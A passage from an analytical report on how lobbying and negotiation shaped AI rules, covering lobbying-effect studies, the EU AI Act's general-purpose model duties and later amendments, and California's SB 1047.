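Lobbying has only a small effect on enactment, according to the estimates, changing a provision's chance by an average of 0.054 percentage points. A lone opponent who spends $3 million lowers the chance by at most 1.2 points, and a lone supporter who spends the same amount raises it by at most 0.05 points. Lobbying still earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent, because a typical provision was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so even a tiny change in its chance of enactment was valuable.

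Suppose an audit clause in an AI bill has a 50 percent chance of passing. Under Kang's formula, that chance falls to 49.4 percent if one opponent spends $3 million against the clause, and to 48.2 percent if the opponent spends $150 million instead.

The advantage of opponents over supporters is the less certain part of the result. Kang infers it partly from opponents' lobbying against provisions that had little chance of passing anyway, and it disappears under a different formula for the contest. It has some outside support from a 2009 study by Baumgartner and colleagues, which Kang cites. They interviewed advocates on 98 policy issues and found that defenders of existing law have several advantages, including the number of veto players a new law has to get past.

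Kang also takes the list of introduced provisions as given, so the estimate doesn't cover clauses that sponsors held back. Kang warns against extending the estimate to other policy fields.

Provisions that failed in one Congress rarely became law in the next four years. Of the 493 that failed, only two did. Both dealt with preventing oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

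### The fall from 55 to 42 percent

A study of one climate bill produced a much larger number. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits under the cap. It passed the House in June 2009, and the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying in those two years, according to Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. (Since filers report a single total, any figure for one bill depends on a rule for dividing up the filings.)

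Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, estimated what all this lobbying did to the bill's chances. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the odds. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on the exchange Intrade that the US would adopt such a system by a set date. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 40 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 40 percent.
2. Work out what the bill was worth to each company by comparing changes in its share price with changes in the odds. Say the odds rise by ten points, and a power company's shares fall half a percent further than the rest of the market would explain. Certain passage would then cost its shareholders about 5 percent.
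3. Match these gains and losses to the lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, whichever side they were on. The direction of the share effect shows who stood to gain and who stood to lose, which the filings leave out.
4. Fit a contest model, in the same family as Kang's, to estimate how effective each side's money was, and use it to calculate the bill's chance without any lobbying.

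The Waxman–Markey climate bill had an estimated 55 percent chance of passing without lobbying and a 42 percent chance with it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Firms expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying than firms expected to lose, but the latter's spending was more effective. Meng and Rode value the 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage.

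The second step has the strongest support. An earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* (Meng 2014), estimated that the bill would have cost listed US companies $150 billion, about 1 percent of their total value. It also looked for signs that investors were reacting to the bill itself. The bill would have given free permits to manufacturing sectors whose energy use passed a 5 percent threshold, and companies in those sectors did better than the others when the bill's odds rose. The bill would also have allowed some trading with the EU's permit market from 2012, and a rise in its odds lowered the price of European permits for that year.

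Trading on Intrade was thin, so a single large bet could have moved the price. Meng therefore relied on busy trading days with major political news that probably wasn't caused by the bill's own prospects. Important dates included November 2009, when Senator Lindsey Graham joined the Senate effort, and April 2010, when he withdrew.

The 13-point estimate is less certain than the share effects because it comes from the contest model. It also omits private companies and advocacy groups, as McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, because Meng and Rode had data only for listed companies, which made up about 86 percent of the spending. Senator Edward Kennedy's death, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, also hurt the bill, as did President Obama's decision to put health care first and the growth of the Tea Party movement. The bill's failure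 would be unsurprising whether its chance of passing was 42 or 55 percent.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Thirteen points is about 240 times Kang's average of 0.054 points. Part of the difference comes from the cases each study covers. More than 70 percent of Kang's provisions never got out of committee. If a provision has a 2 percent chance of passing, its opponents can't lower that by more than two points, however much they spend. Waxman-Markey had passed one chamber and had close to even odds, so lobbying could lower its chances by much more.

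The sums of money are also very different. Kang's coal coalition spent about $290,000 on each provision it lobbied on. If all $700 million had opposed the bill, Kang's formula would lower the bill's chances from 55 percent to 52 percent with one coalition spending it all, and to about 48 percent with four coalitions splitting it equally, since the formula gives the most weight to each coalition's first dollars. Spending on this scale is far outside Kang's data, and much of the money in fact supported the bill, so I wouldn't put weight on either estimate.

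 They do suggest that the scale of the spending, and the number of separate lobbies, could account for a good part of the gap.

Differences in method probably explain the rest. Kang infers what individual provisions were worth to an industry from how it lobbied, while Meng and Rode measure the value of a whole bill from share prices. When Kang reran the analysis with bills as the unit, the estimated effect rose from 0.054 to 0.144 points.

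An incident-reporting clause in a long AI bill looks more like one of Kang's provisions. A bill that let an authority block new models would look more like Waxman-Markey, since a few companies would have a great deal of revenue at stake. Both studies estimate how lobbying affects a text already before legislators, but a clause can lower a bill's chances in other ways too.

### Share prices and AI rules

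*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, uses share prices to study the EU AI Act. It is an event study, which compares how shares moved around an announcement with how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, companies with a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and differences in company size or lobbying don't explain it. Investors apparently thought that companies used to European rules would cope better with a new one.

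This fits the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. Companies with such an advantage have less reason to fight the rule than their compliance costs alone would suggest. But a comparison between companies doesn't show whether the proposal raised or lowered share prices overall. It also has little bearing on frontier provisions, because the 2021 proposal classified AI by use, and negotiators seriously took up general models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

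The fall in technology shares after the US midterm elections of November 2026 was much larger and is harder to interpret. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day the Dow Jones index had its best day since April 2025, according to Conlon, Leask and colleagues (2026) in *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points*. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, losing about $2.5 trillion in market value, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell 9 and 17 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

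Most explanations at the time involved data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres, and *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) linked it to fears that new Democratic governors would pause their construction. *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* (KSL, 2026) mentioned the Democratic victory in the Texas governor's race. Conlon and colleagues added explanations that have little to do with policy, including a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm and a move by investors into safer shares. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) treated the fall as a response to the new Congress's likely influence on AI, including its regulation.

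The details suggest that investors feared limits on data centres more than safety rules. Some of the heaviest losses fell on companies that rent out computing power, such as CoreWeave, down 14 percent during the day, and Iren, down 19 percent, whereas audits or deployment bars would affect model developers first. Alphabet and Meta also fell, according to Smith, so investors may have had some fear of rules on models too. Shares linked to AI had already slipped on 4 November while the wider market rose, which suggests that the election affected them. But the election changed the odds of data-centre limits, state laws, federal safety rules and much else at once, so nobody can say how much of the $2.5 trillion was due to the prospect of audits.

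### Repeating the study for an AI bill

McMahon reports that Meng and Rode think their method would work in other policy fields. To apply it to a frontier AI bill, researchers would need a prediction market on that bill, with enough trading over several months and enough political news to move the odds. It would also help if Congress were considering only one serious proposal, as it was with Waxman-Markey and its Senate version. POGO, however, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

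Share prices would be a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held while California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws, so they had no public share prices to reflect investors' views of those laws. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed, but frontier models are one part of their very large businesses. If an audit duty would cost a $3 trillion company $300 million in total, or 0.01 percent of its value, a 20-point rise in the bill's odds of passing should lower its shares by 0.002 percent. Large technology shares often move by 1 percent in a day for no obvious reason. A deployment bar might cost enough to have a detectable effect, and so might a bill that covered the whole industry, as Waxman-Markey did.

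The lobbying data would also be sparser. Even if the five companies in the table had spent all their lobbying money on one frontier AI bill, two years at their second-quarter rate would total about $126 million, compared with over $700 million for Waxman-Markey.

All this would produce an estimate for a whole bill. To get one for a single clause, a researcher could compare developers on either side of an AI bill's compute threshold, as Meng did with companies on either side of the free-permit threshold. But very few developers are close to any such threshold, so there would be almost none to compare.

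Another option is a pair of conditional bets on whether the bill becomes law, one that applies if its final text includes audits and one that applies if it doesn't. Traders would get their money back if the condition wasn't met. The difference between the two prices would seem to show how much the audit clause hurts the bill's chances, but that estimate could be badly wrong. Sponsors tend to keep a demanding clause when their bill is likely to pass and drop it when the bill is in trouble, so the version with audits could have better odds even if audits lost votes.

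## What was conceded in the EU AI Act

Readers can compare successive drafts of a law to trace concessions clause by clause, whereas lobbying reports and share prices describe a whole bill at best. The EU AI Act suits this method well because negotiators rewrote its rules for general-purpose AI models (models such as GPT-4 that can serve many uses) several times in the second half of 2023, and most of the drafts leaked.

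### Comparing the drafts

The method is to pick one duty, find its wording in each version, and note when the wording changed and who had objected shortly before. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, followed the sequence while the talks were still going on. These are the main versions:

| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on every "foundation model", whatever its use |
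| 5 November 2023 | Spanish presidency's draft | Transparency for all; risk assessment, audits and registration for the most powerful |
| 18 November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first |
| 19 November 2023 | Commission's compromise | Documentation for all; extra monitoring for models with "systemic risk"; non-binding codes |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Transparency for all; further duties above a compute threshold |
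| 2024 | Published Act | As in the deal, with the detail filled in |

The Commission's compromise replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", but the two terms cover much the same thing.

How much the Parliament seems to have lost depends on the starting point. The 2021 proposal had no rules for these models, so every duty the final Act attaches to them is a gain. But the Act is a retreat from the Parliament's own position, which members adopted by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Members wrote that position before bargaining with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and negotiators who expect to lose ground usually ask for more than they need.

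The drafts between the Parliament's June 2023 text and the published Act help establish what caused each concession. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the deletion of most of the Parliament's binding obligations in December 2023 to a French, German and Italian front. But according to Taylor Wessing, the Parliament had given up its plan for equal rules on all foundation models by the trilogue of 24 October, more than three weeks before the three governments circulated their paper. Comparing only the June text with the final Act would therefore lead readers to blame the paper for this earlier concession. Companies had been lobbying the governments since the summer, however, and may have influenced that step too.

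### What the closed talks hide

Trilogues have no public minutes. Negotiators work from a table that shows each institution's wording side by side, with a last column for the agreed text. The Council also restricts many of its own drafts. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), from a later negotiation, is marked LIMITE, which keeps a document among officials until the Council releases it. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argues that this secrecy favours lobbyists with the money and contacts to follow the talks anyway.

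The final session in December 2023 lasted 36 hours, and Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the details of the deal stayed unclear for weeks. In January 2024 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the negotiators' full table, which let outsiders read the agreed wording before the official text came out. The November drafts are more useful for estimating political cost because they show the text while it was still in dispute.

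Negotiators may accept a softer clause in one chapter to win a point in another, and even a complete set of drafts doesn't record those trades. Leaks are also selective. The three governments' paper reached Euractiv, Reuters and Table.Media within about two days, which suggests that someone wanted it read. Governments that expect a paper to appear in the press may take a harder line in it than they would in negotiations.

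### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

Spain held the Council's presidency and negotiated for the governments. On 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), officials from some of the largest member states said at a technical meeting that they opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives left about two hours early. France and Germany led the objections, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint document, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which carried a Reuters report. There would be no sanctions at the start, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation'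 for foundation models* (2023).

The governments' main argument, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, was that the AI Act regulates uses of AI, and that the risks lie in those uses and not in the technology. They also objected to putting untested norms into a statute (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023). Behind these objections was a fear that strict rules would stop European developers from catching up with their American rivals, which had more computing power, money, data and talent.

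The argument about design has some force, since the 2021 proposal did sort AI by use, but a company building a product on someone else's model can't test or repair the model itself. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* makes this objection and adds that the governments' plan would have moved compliance and liability costs onto thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. The argument about industry was stronger against the Parliament's text than against the Spanish draft. Taylor Wessing points out that the heavier tier would mainly have affected the leading developers, most of them from outside Europe.

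This dispute may have nearly ended the talks. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that on the day of the walkout the Act had seemed to have "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. Five days later he put it at 50-50. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called foundation models the "most difficult" of three open disputes. The other two were over police use of biometric identification in public places and how to divide enforcement between national and EU authorities.

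Zenner published a rare estimate of P₁, the chance of passing with the contested provision, but nobody published P₀, the chance without it. Suppose P₀ was 60 percent, because the dispute over biometrics could have stopped the Act anyway. Then the rules for foundation models lowered the chance of passing by 50 to 60 percentage points on the day of the walkout, but by only 10 points five days later. The Commission had still not put forward its compromise by then, and the estimate changed because Zenner's expectations did. Zenner was also estimating the chance of finishing before the European elections of June 2024, so some of the failures in that estimate would only have been delays.

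The chance of the Act passing without these rules (P₀) may also have been well below 60 percent. The Parliament's side walked out because governments wanted to remove the rules, and a group of AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models would be a "historic failure". The Act might have lost the Parliament's support without these rules, or the Council's with strict ones. The three governments needed only one more state to block the law, so their threat was credible. The episode is good evidence that disagreement over the rules endangered the Act, but much weaker evidence that including them made it less likely to pass than leaving them out.

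### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two small companies did much to sway these governments. Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, had 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Mistral's representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. The company's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who had called for more regulation while in office in 2022. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former colleagues in the government. Mistral and another startup, Dust, also dined with President Macron, and Dust's founder later wrote about saying something one week and seeing the state announce it the next.

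The German company Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI, and afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI.

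Meetings alone don't show influence. Aleph Alpha's position papers, which the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, are better evidence. In them, the company argued that lawmakers should regulate applications and leave models alone, and the joint paper rests on the same argument. Still, German officials had their own reasons to like it. In April 2023, two months before the first of the 12 meetings, an internal memo at the economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI. The companies probably supplied arguments and a national success story to officials who already wanted one, much as Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists helping their allies.

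The opponents' spending is a poor guide to the political cost of the rules, because two startups achieved more through the French and German governments than their lobbying budgets in Brussels would suggest. Bertuzzi reported that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying as a front for Microsoft. The timing of the deal alone doesn't show that it had.

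Both founders were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called it "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis called it "fine", crediting improvements "on the finish line". They had therefore opposed particular wording, and the negotiators ended their opposition by making concessions.

### What became of each duty

The Parliament put its duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b, which applied to every such model. The Spanish draft reserved the heavier duties for the most powerful models and gave the Commission 18 months after the Act took effect to define which models those were. The Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself, and largely got it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add other models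 to the category and must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ operations as one criterion for a general-purpose model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The heavier duties start at 100 times that amount of computation. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the higher threshold in early 2024. Developers have since trained models with more computation, so the threshold now covers more of them. The concession on scope looked very large in 2023, but it has shrunk without a new vote and will keep shrinking unless the Commission raises the threshold.

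Most of the substantive requirements survived for models above that line. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act. The Parliament's Article 28b had already included evaluation and cybersecurity, but not incident reporting for these models. Negotiators added that duty during the same talks that nearly broke down, which fits the prediction that reporting duties meet little resistance.

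The requirements for outside review were cut back even more. Article 28b had called for independent experts to help assess models. The Spanish draft required audits of the most powerful models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* describes these audits as an external review after release, in addition to adversarial testing before it. Article 55 of the final Act requires no outside audit, and developers run the evaluations themselves. The European Commission may choose to evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do it. In 2026 it adopted detailed rules on how developers must give access, including to source code.

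Registration requirements also became lighter. The Spanish draft would have put the most powerful models in the EU's public database. Their developers now notify the Commission instead, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. That document also lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content as duties for all general-purpose models.

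Developers of open-source models publish them for anyone to use and modify. The Parliament's text applied to these models as it did to other foundation models. The Act exempts them from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 53*). Mistral had built its early reputation on open models, so the exemption mattered a good deal to it, though other open-source developers wanted it too.

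The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. For that year, developers had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. This was close to what the three governments had asked for, but EU laws often phase in penalties, and the drafts don't show whether the delay was a concession to them.

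The Act also contains a weaker form of a deployment bar. The Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. This power applies only after release, since the Act requires no licence or prior approval. It is still the most severe item in the chapter, and it survived talks in which three large governments had opposed having a chapter at all. Those governments may have objected less to a rarely used power than to the cost of yearly audits. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, both well below the threshold, may also not have expected the Commission to use it on them.

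The last change lets developers show that they comply by relying on a code of practice until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Developers that stay outside the code must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The three governments seem to have got half of what they wanted, because the Act includes the code but also binding duties and fines. But the Parliament said in its press release on the December deal that its own members had insisted on reliance on codes, so it is unclear from the texts which side gave way.

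### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published the finished code of practice in July 2025, after a long drafting process led by independent experts. It has a transparency chapter and a copyright chapter for all general-purpose models, and a safety and security chapter for those with systemic risk. Companies could sign some chapters without the others, so their choices are one of the few sources on what individual developers thought of each group of duties.

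OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. For xAI, at least, the duties meant to prevent disasters were easier to accept than those about training data. The safety chapter also restored some outside review. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators before release unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

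A signature is weak evidence of support, however. The Act's duties bind every developer, so refusing the code didn't free Meta from them. Signing gives a company an easier way to show compliance and a better relationship with the regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* mentions that Anthropic is in regular contact with the AI Office as a signatory. The Act had also been law for almost a year by July 2025, so signing the safety chapter then shows that a company can tolerate these duties, but not that it would have accepted them in 2023.

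### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies had complained about compliance costs and late technical standards, so the amendments were a chance to remove the rules they disliked most. If the duties on the most capable models had been a lasting drain on the EU's political capital, we would expect the amendments to weaken those duties.

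The main concession was a delay to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date for most of these from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio or text got four more months to mark the output as artificial if their systems were already on the market. The regulation also replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

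The hardest fight was over AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The centre-right in the Parliament, with German backing, wanted this AI to follow those laws instead of the AI Act. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but the Social Democrats in his own coalition wrote to their European colleagues urging them to resist the change. The talks broke down in late April 2026 over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute. On 7 May the negotiators agreed to exempt only machinery, according to Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Machinery is covered by one of the twelve product laws that were in dispute, and the Commission must still write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

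The two chambers also reversed some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they judge exempt from the high-risk rules. The negotiators kept a simpler form of registration, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*. Members of the European Parliament voted on their amendments on 26 March and on the agreed text on 16 June, and it became law in July, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

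The amendments did not change the duties on the most capable models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they neither suspend nor defer the obligations for general-purpose models, and National Law Review lists the systemic-risk duties among those that continue as planned. The wording of the compute threshold, Article 55 and the fines is unchanged. The only paragraph that changed in the chapter on general-purpose models covers codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

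Companies that build both a model and a product on top of it now face more supervision. The AI Office has sole responsibility for most such products, which would include a developer's own chatbot. It can enter business premises, order access to systems, appoint outside auditors, take a product off the market and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

The simplest reading is that these duties had become politically easy to keep. Other explanations fit as well. The duties had applied since August 2025, so anyone who wanted to weaken them had to assemble a majority against existing law, whereas in 2023 the rules' supporters had to assemble one. The high-risk rules had a looming deadline and no finished standards, which gave their opponents a practical argument that did not apply to Article 55. Events also made it a bad time for politicians to propose lighter cybersecurity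 duties for models like Mythos, which Anthropic had held back for fear that it could exploit software flaws. The Parliament had invited Anthropic to a hearing on the model, and the newsletter that reported the breakdown of the talks also reported the invitation.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A company may not release a system for which such output is a foreseeable result unless it has reasonable safeguards. Negotiators added this condition on release within months, after a scandal in early 2026 over images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. They disagreed about its scope but not about whether to have one. A severe rule can therefore pass easily when the harm is specific, visible and already happening, an advantage that rules against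 a future catastrophe lack.

### The AI Liability Directive

Liability rules never got as far as these other provisions. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to help people win compensation for damage caused by AI. Courts would have presumed that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's negotiators suspended work on the proposal until the AI Act was finished.

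Writers give different dates for the end of the proposal because the Commission withdrew it in stages. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. It formally approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the official notice on 6 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

The Commission said it was withdrawing its proposed AI liability directive because there was no "foreseeable agreement", and it left open whether it would present a new proposal, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have played a part but finds that the proposal already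 had poor prospects. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent, partly because the EU was extending its product liability law to software at the same time. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it.

This history doesn't show a high political cost in the sense of fierce opposition. The governments had an alternative and little interest in a second law, so nobody used their political influence to save the liability bill. Because liability was in a separate bill, its failure didn't damage the AI Act. Its backers might have done better by putting liability in the Act, but that might also have caused both to fail.

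### Kept, weakened, delayed or dropped

The table compares the strongest version on the negotiating table with the law as it stood in December 2026.

| Provision | Strongest version | Law in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the main duties | All foundation models | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or named by the Commission | Weakened |
| Documentation and copyright policy | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with some open-source exemptions | Kept |
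| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Required | Required above the threshold | Kept for the largest models |
| Incident reporting | Absent in June 2023 | Required above the threshold | Added |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required above the threshold | Kept for the largest models |
| Outside review | Regular audits of the most powerful models | Experts whom the Commission may appoint; evaluators under the voluntary code | Weakened |
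| Public registration of models | EU database | Notice to the Commission | Weakened |
| Open-source models | Same duties as others | Exempt from some documentation below the threshold | Weakened |
| Fines | From the start of the duties | One year later | Delayed |
| High-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Delayed |
| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | Under machinery law | Weakened |
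| Liability directive | Presumption that the AI caused the damage | Withdrawn | Dropped |

On this evidence, EU negotiators agreed more easily on testing, reporting and security duties for developers than on outside audits. The table can't prove that the audits caused the trouble in November 2023, because the governments objected to the whole chapter and the negotiators changed several clauses at once. It also can't show what the Parliament gave up to keep the other duties. The final Act allows police more exceptions for facial recognition than the Parliament had wanted, and the members may have accepted them to save Article 55. If they did, that concession is part of the political cost of the model rules, though it appears in a different chapter.

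## State frontier bills in California and New York

The EU wrote its rules for frontier models only once, so nobody can compare the AI Act with a version that left out the contested clauses. American states come closer to allowing that comparison. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, sponsored two frontier bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a milder version.

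The provisions Wiener left out of the second California bill may not explain why the first failed. The roll calls don't fit that explanation very well, and much besides the text changed during the year.

### SB 1047 before the summer

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version that senators considered in April. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and other models likely to perform as well. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. A developer that could rule this out would certify so under penalty of perjury and be exempt from many of the other duties. Otherwise, the developer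 had to protect the model against theft, keep the means to shut it down, test it, and refrain from training or releasing it while an unreasonable risk remained.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have reviewed the certificates and written guidance. Cloud companies would have had to check their customers, and both they and the developers would have had to publish uniform prices, a clause meant to protect startups. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller firms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised this plan.

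At this stage the bill had 41 registered supporters and nine opponents, all of them business associations. It went through three Senate committees without a no vote, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

The bill then went to the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, where it became stricter. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the changes. The exemption for developers who certified their models as safe was removed, a five-member Board of Frontier Models would oversee the division, and from 2028 developers would have to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model. The committee's staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do most of what it required,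 and the members approved it 8 to 0.

### The August amendments

In August the bill reached the Assembly's appropriations committee, which holds costly bills in a "suspense file" and then decides on many of them at one sitting. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, whose bill to fine social media companies came out of the Senate's equivalent committee with lower fines, told Pluribus News that the tech lobby has relationships at "very specific pain points" in the process (*AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*). On 15 August the Assembly committee passed SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3, with a long list of amendments from Wiener.

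*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, describes Wiener's amendments. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division because critics feared its overhead, and gave its main jobs to an existing state agency. The amendments kept the Board, expanded it to nine members, and removed the penalty of perjury. Developers would instead send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, subject to the ordinary law on false documents.

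The change to lawsuits was narrower than headlines suggested. The April version already required harm or an imminent threat before the attorney general could seek an order to shut down or delete a model, but it put no such limit on civil penalties. Wiener extended the limit to penalties, so a developer that skipped its safety tests without hurting or endangering anyone would have faced no fine. The attorney general could still sue before any harm occurred if the danger was imminent, and could still seek an injunction.

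Wiener also changed the standard of conduct for developers from "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm to "reasonable care", a familiar test in negligence law. The uniform price rule was dropped after both larger companies and startups, its intended beneficiaries, objected. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill, which addressed a fear among open-source developers.

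The disclosure and audit requirements became stricter while the rest of the bill softened. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports, which they would previously have sent to the regulator. The audits gained binding rules, and auditors who lied would face fines. By the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the audits had also moved up from 2028 to 2026, but they had become yearly reviews and were no longer a condition of release.

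The final text still barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It still required shutdown capability, audits, customer checks by cloud companies, incident reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers, including those who worked for contractors. Wiener's concessions mostly concerned who would enforce these duties, when, and to what legal standard.

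The concessions also annoyed some people on his own side. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who ran the Transparency Coalition, wrote in *California SB 1047* that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Their nonprofit had at first seen the bill as a fair-minded effort. Anthropic became more favorable to the bill and wrote to Newsom that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

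### More opponents, fewer votes

Pluribus News reported that by the end of the session, more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against SB 1047, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. That suggests there were about 50 supporters, hardly more than in April, while the opposition had grown roughly 17-fold.

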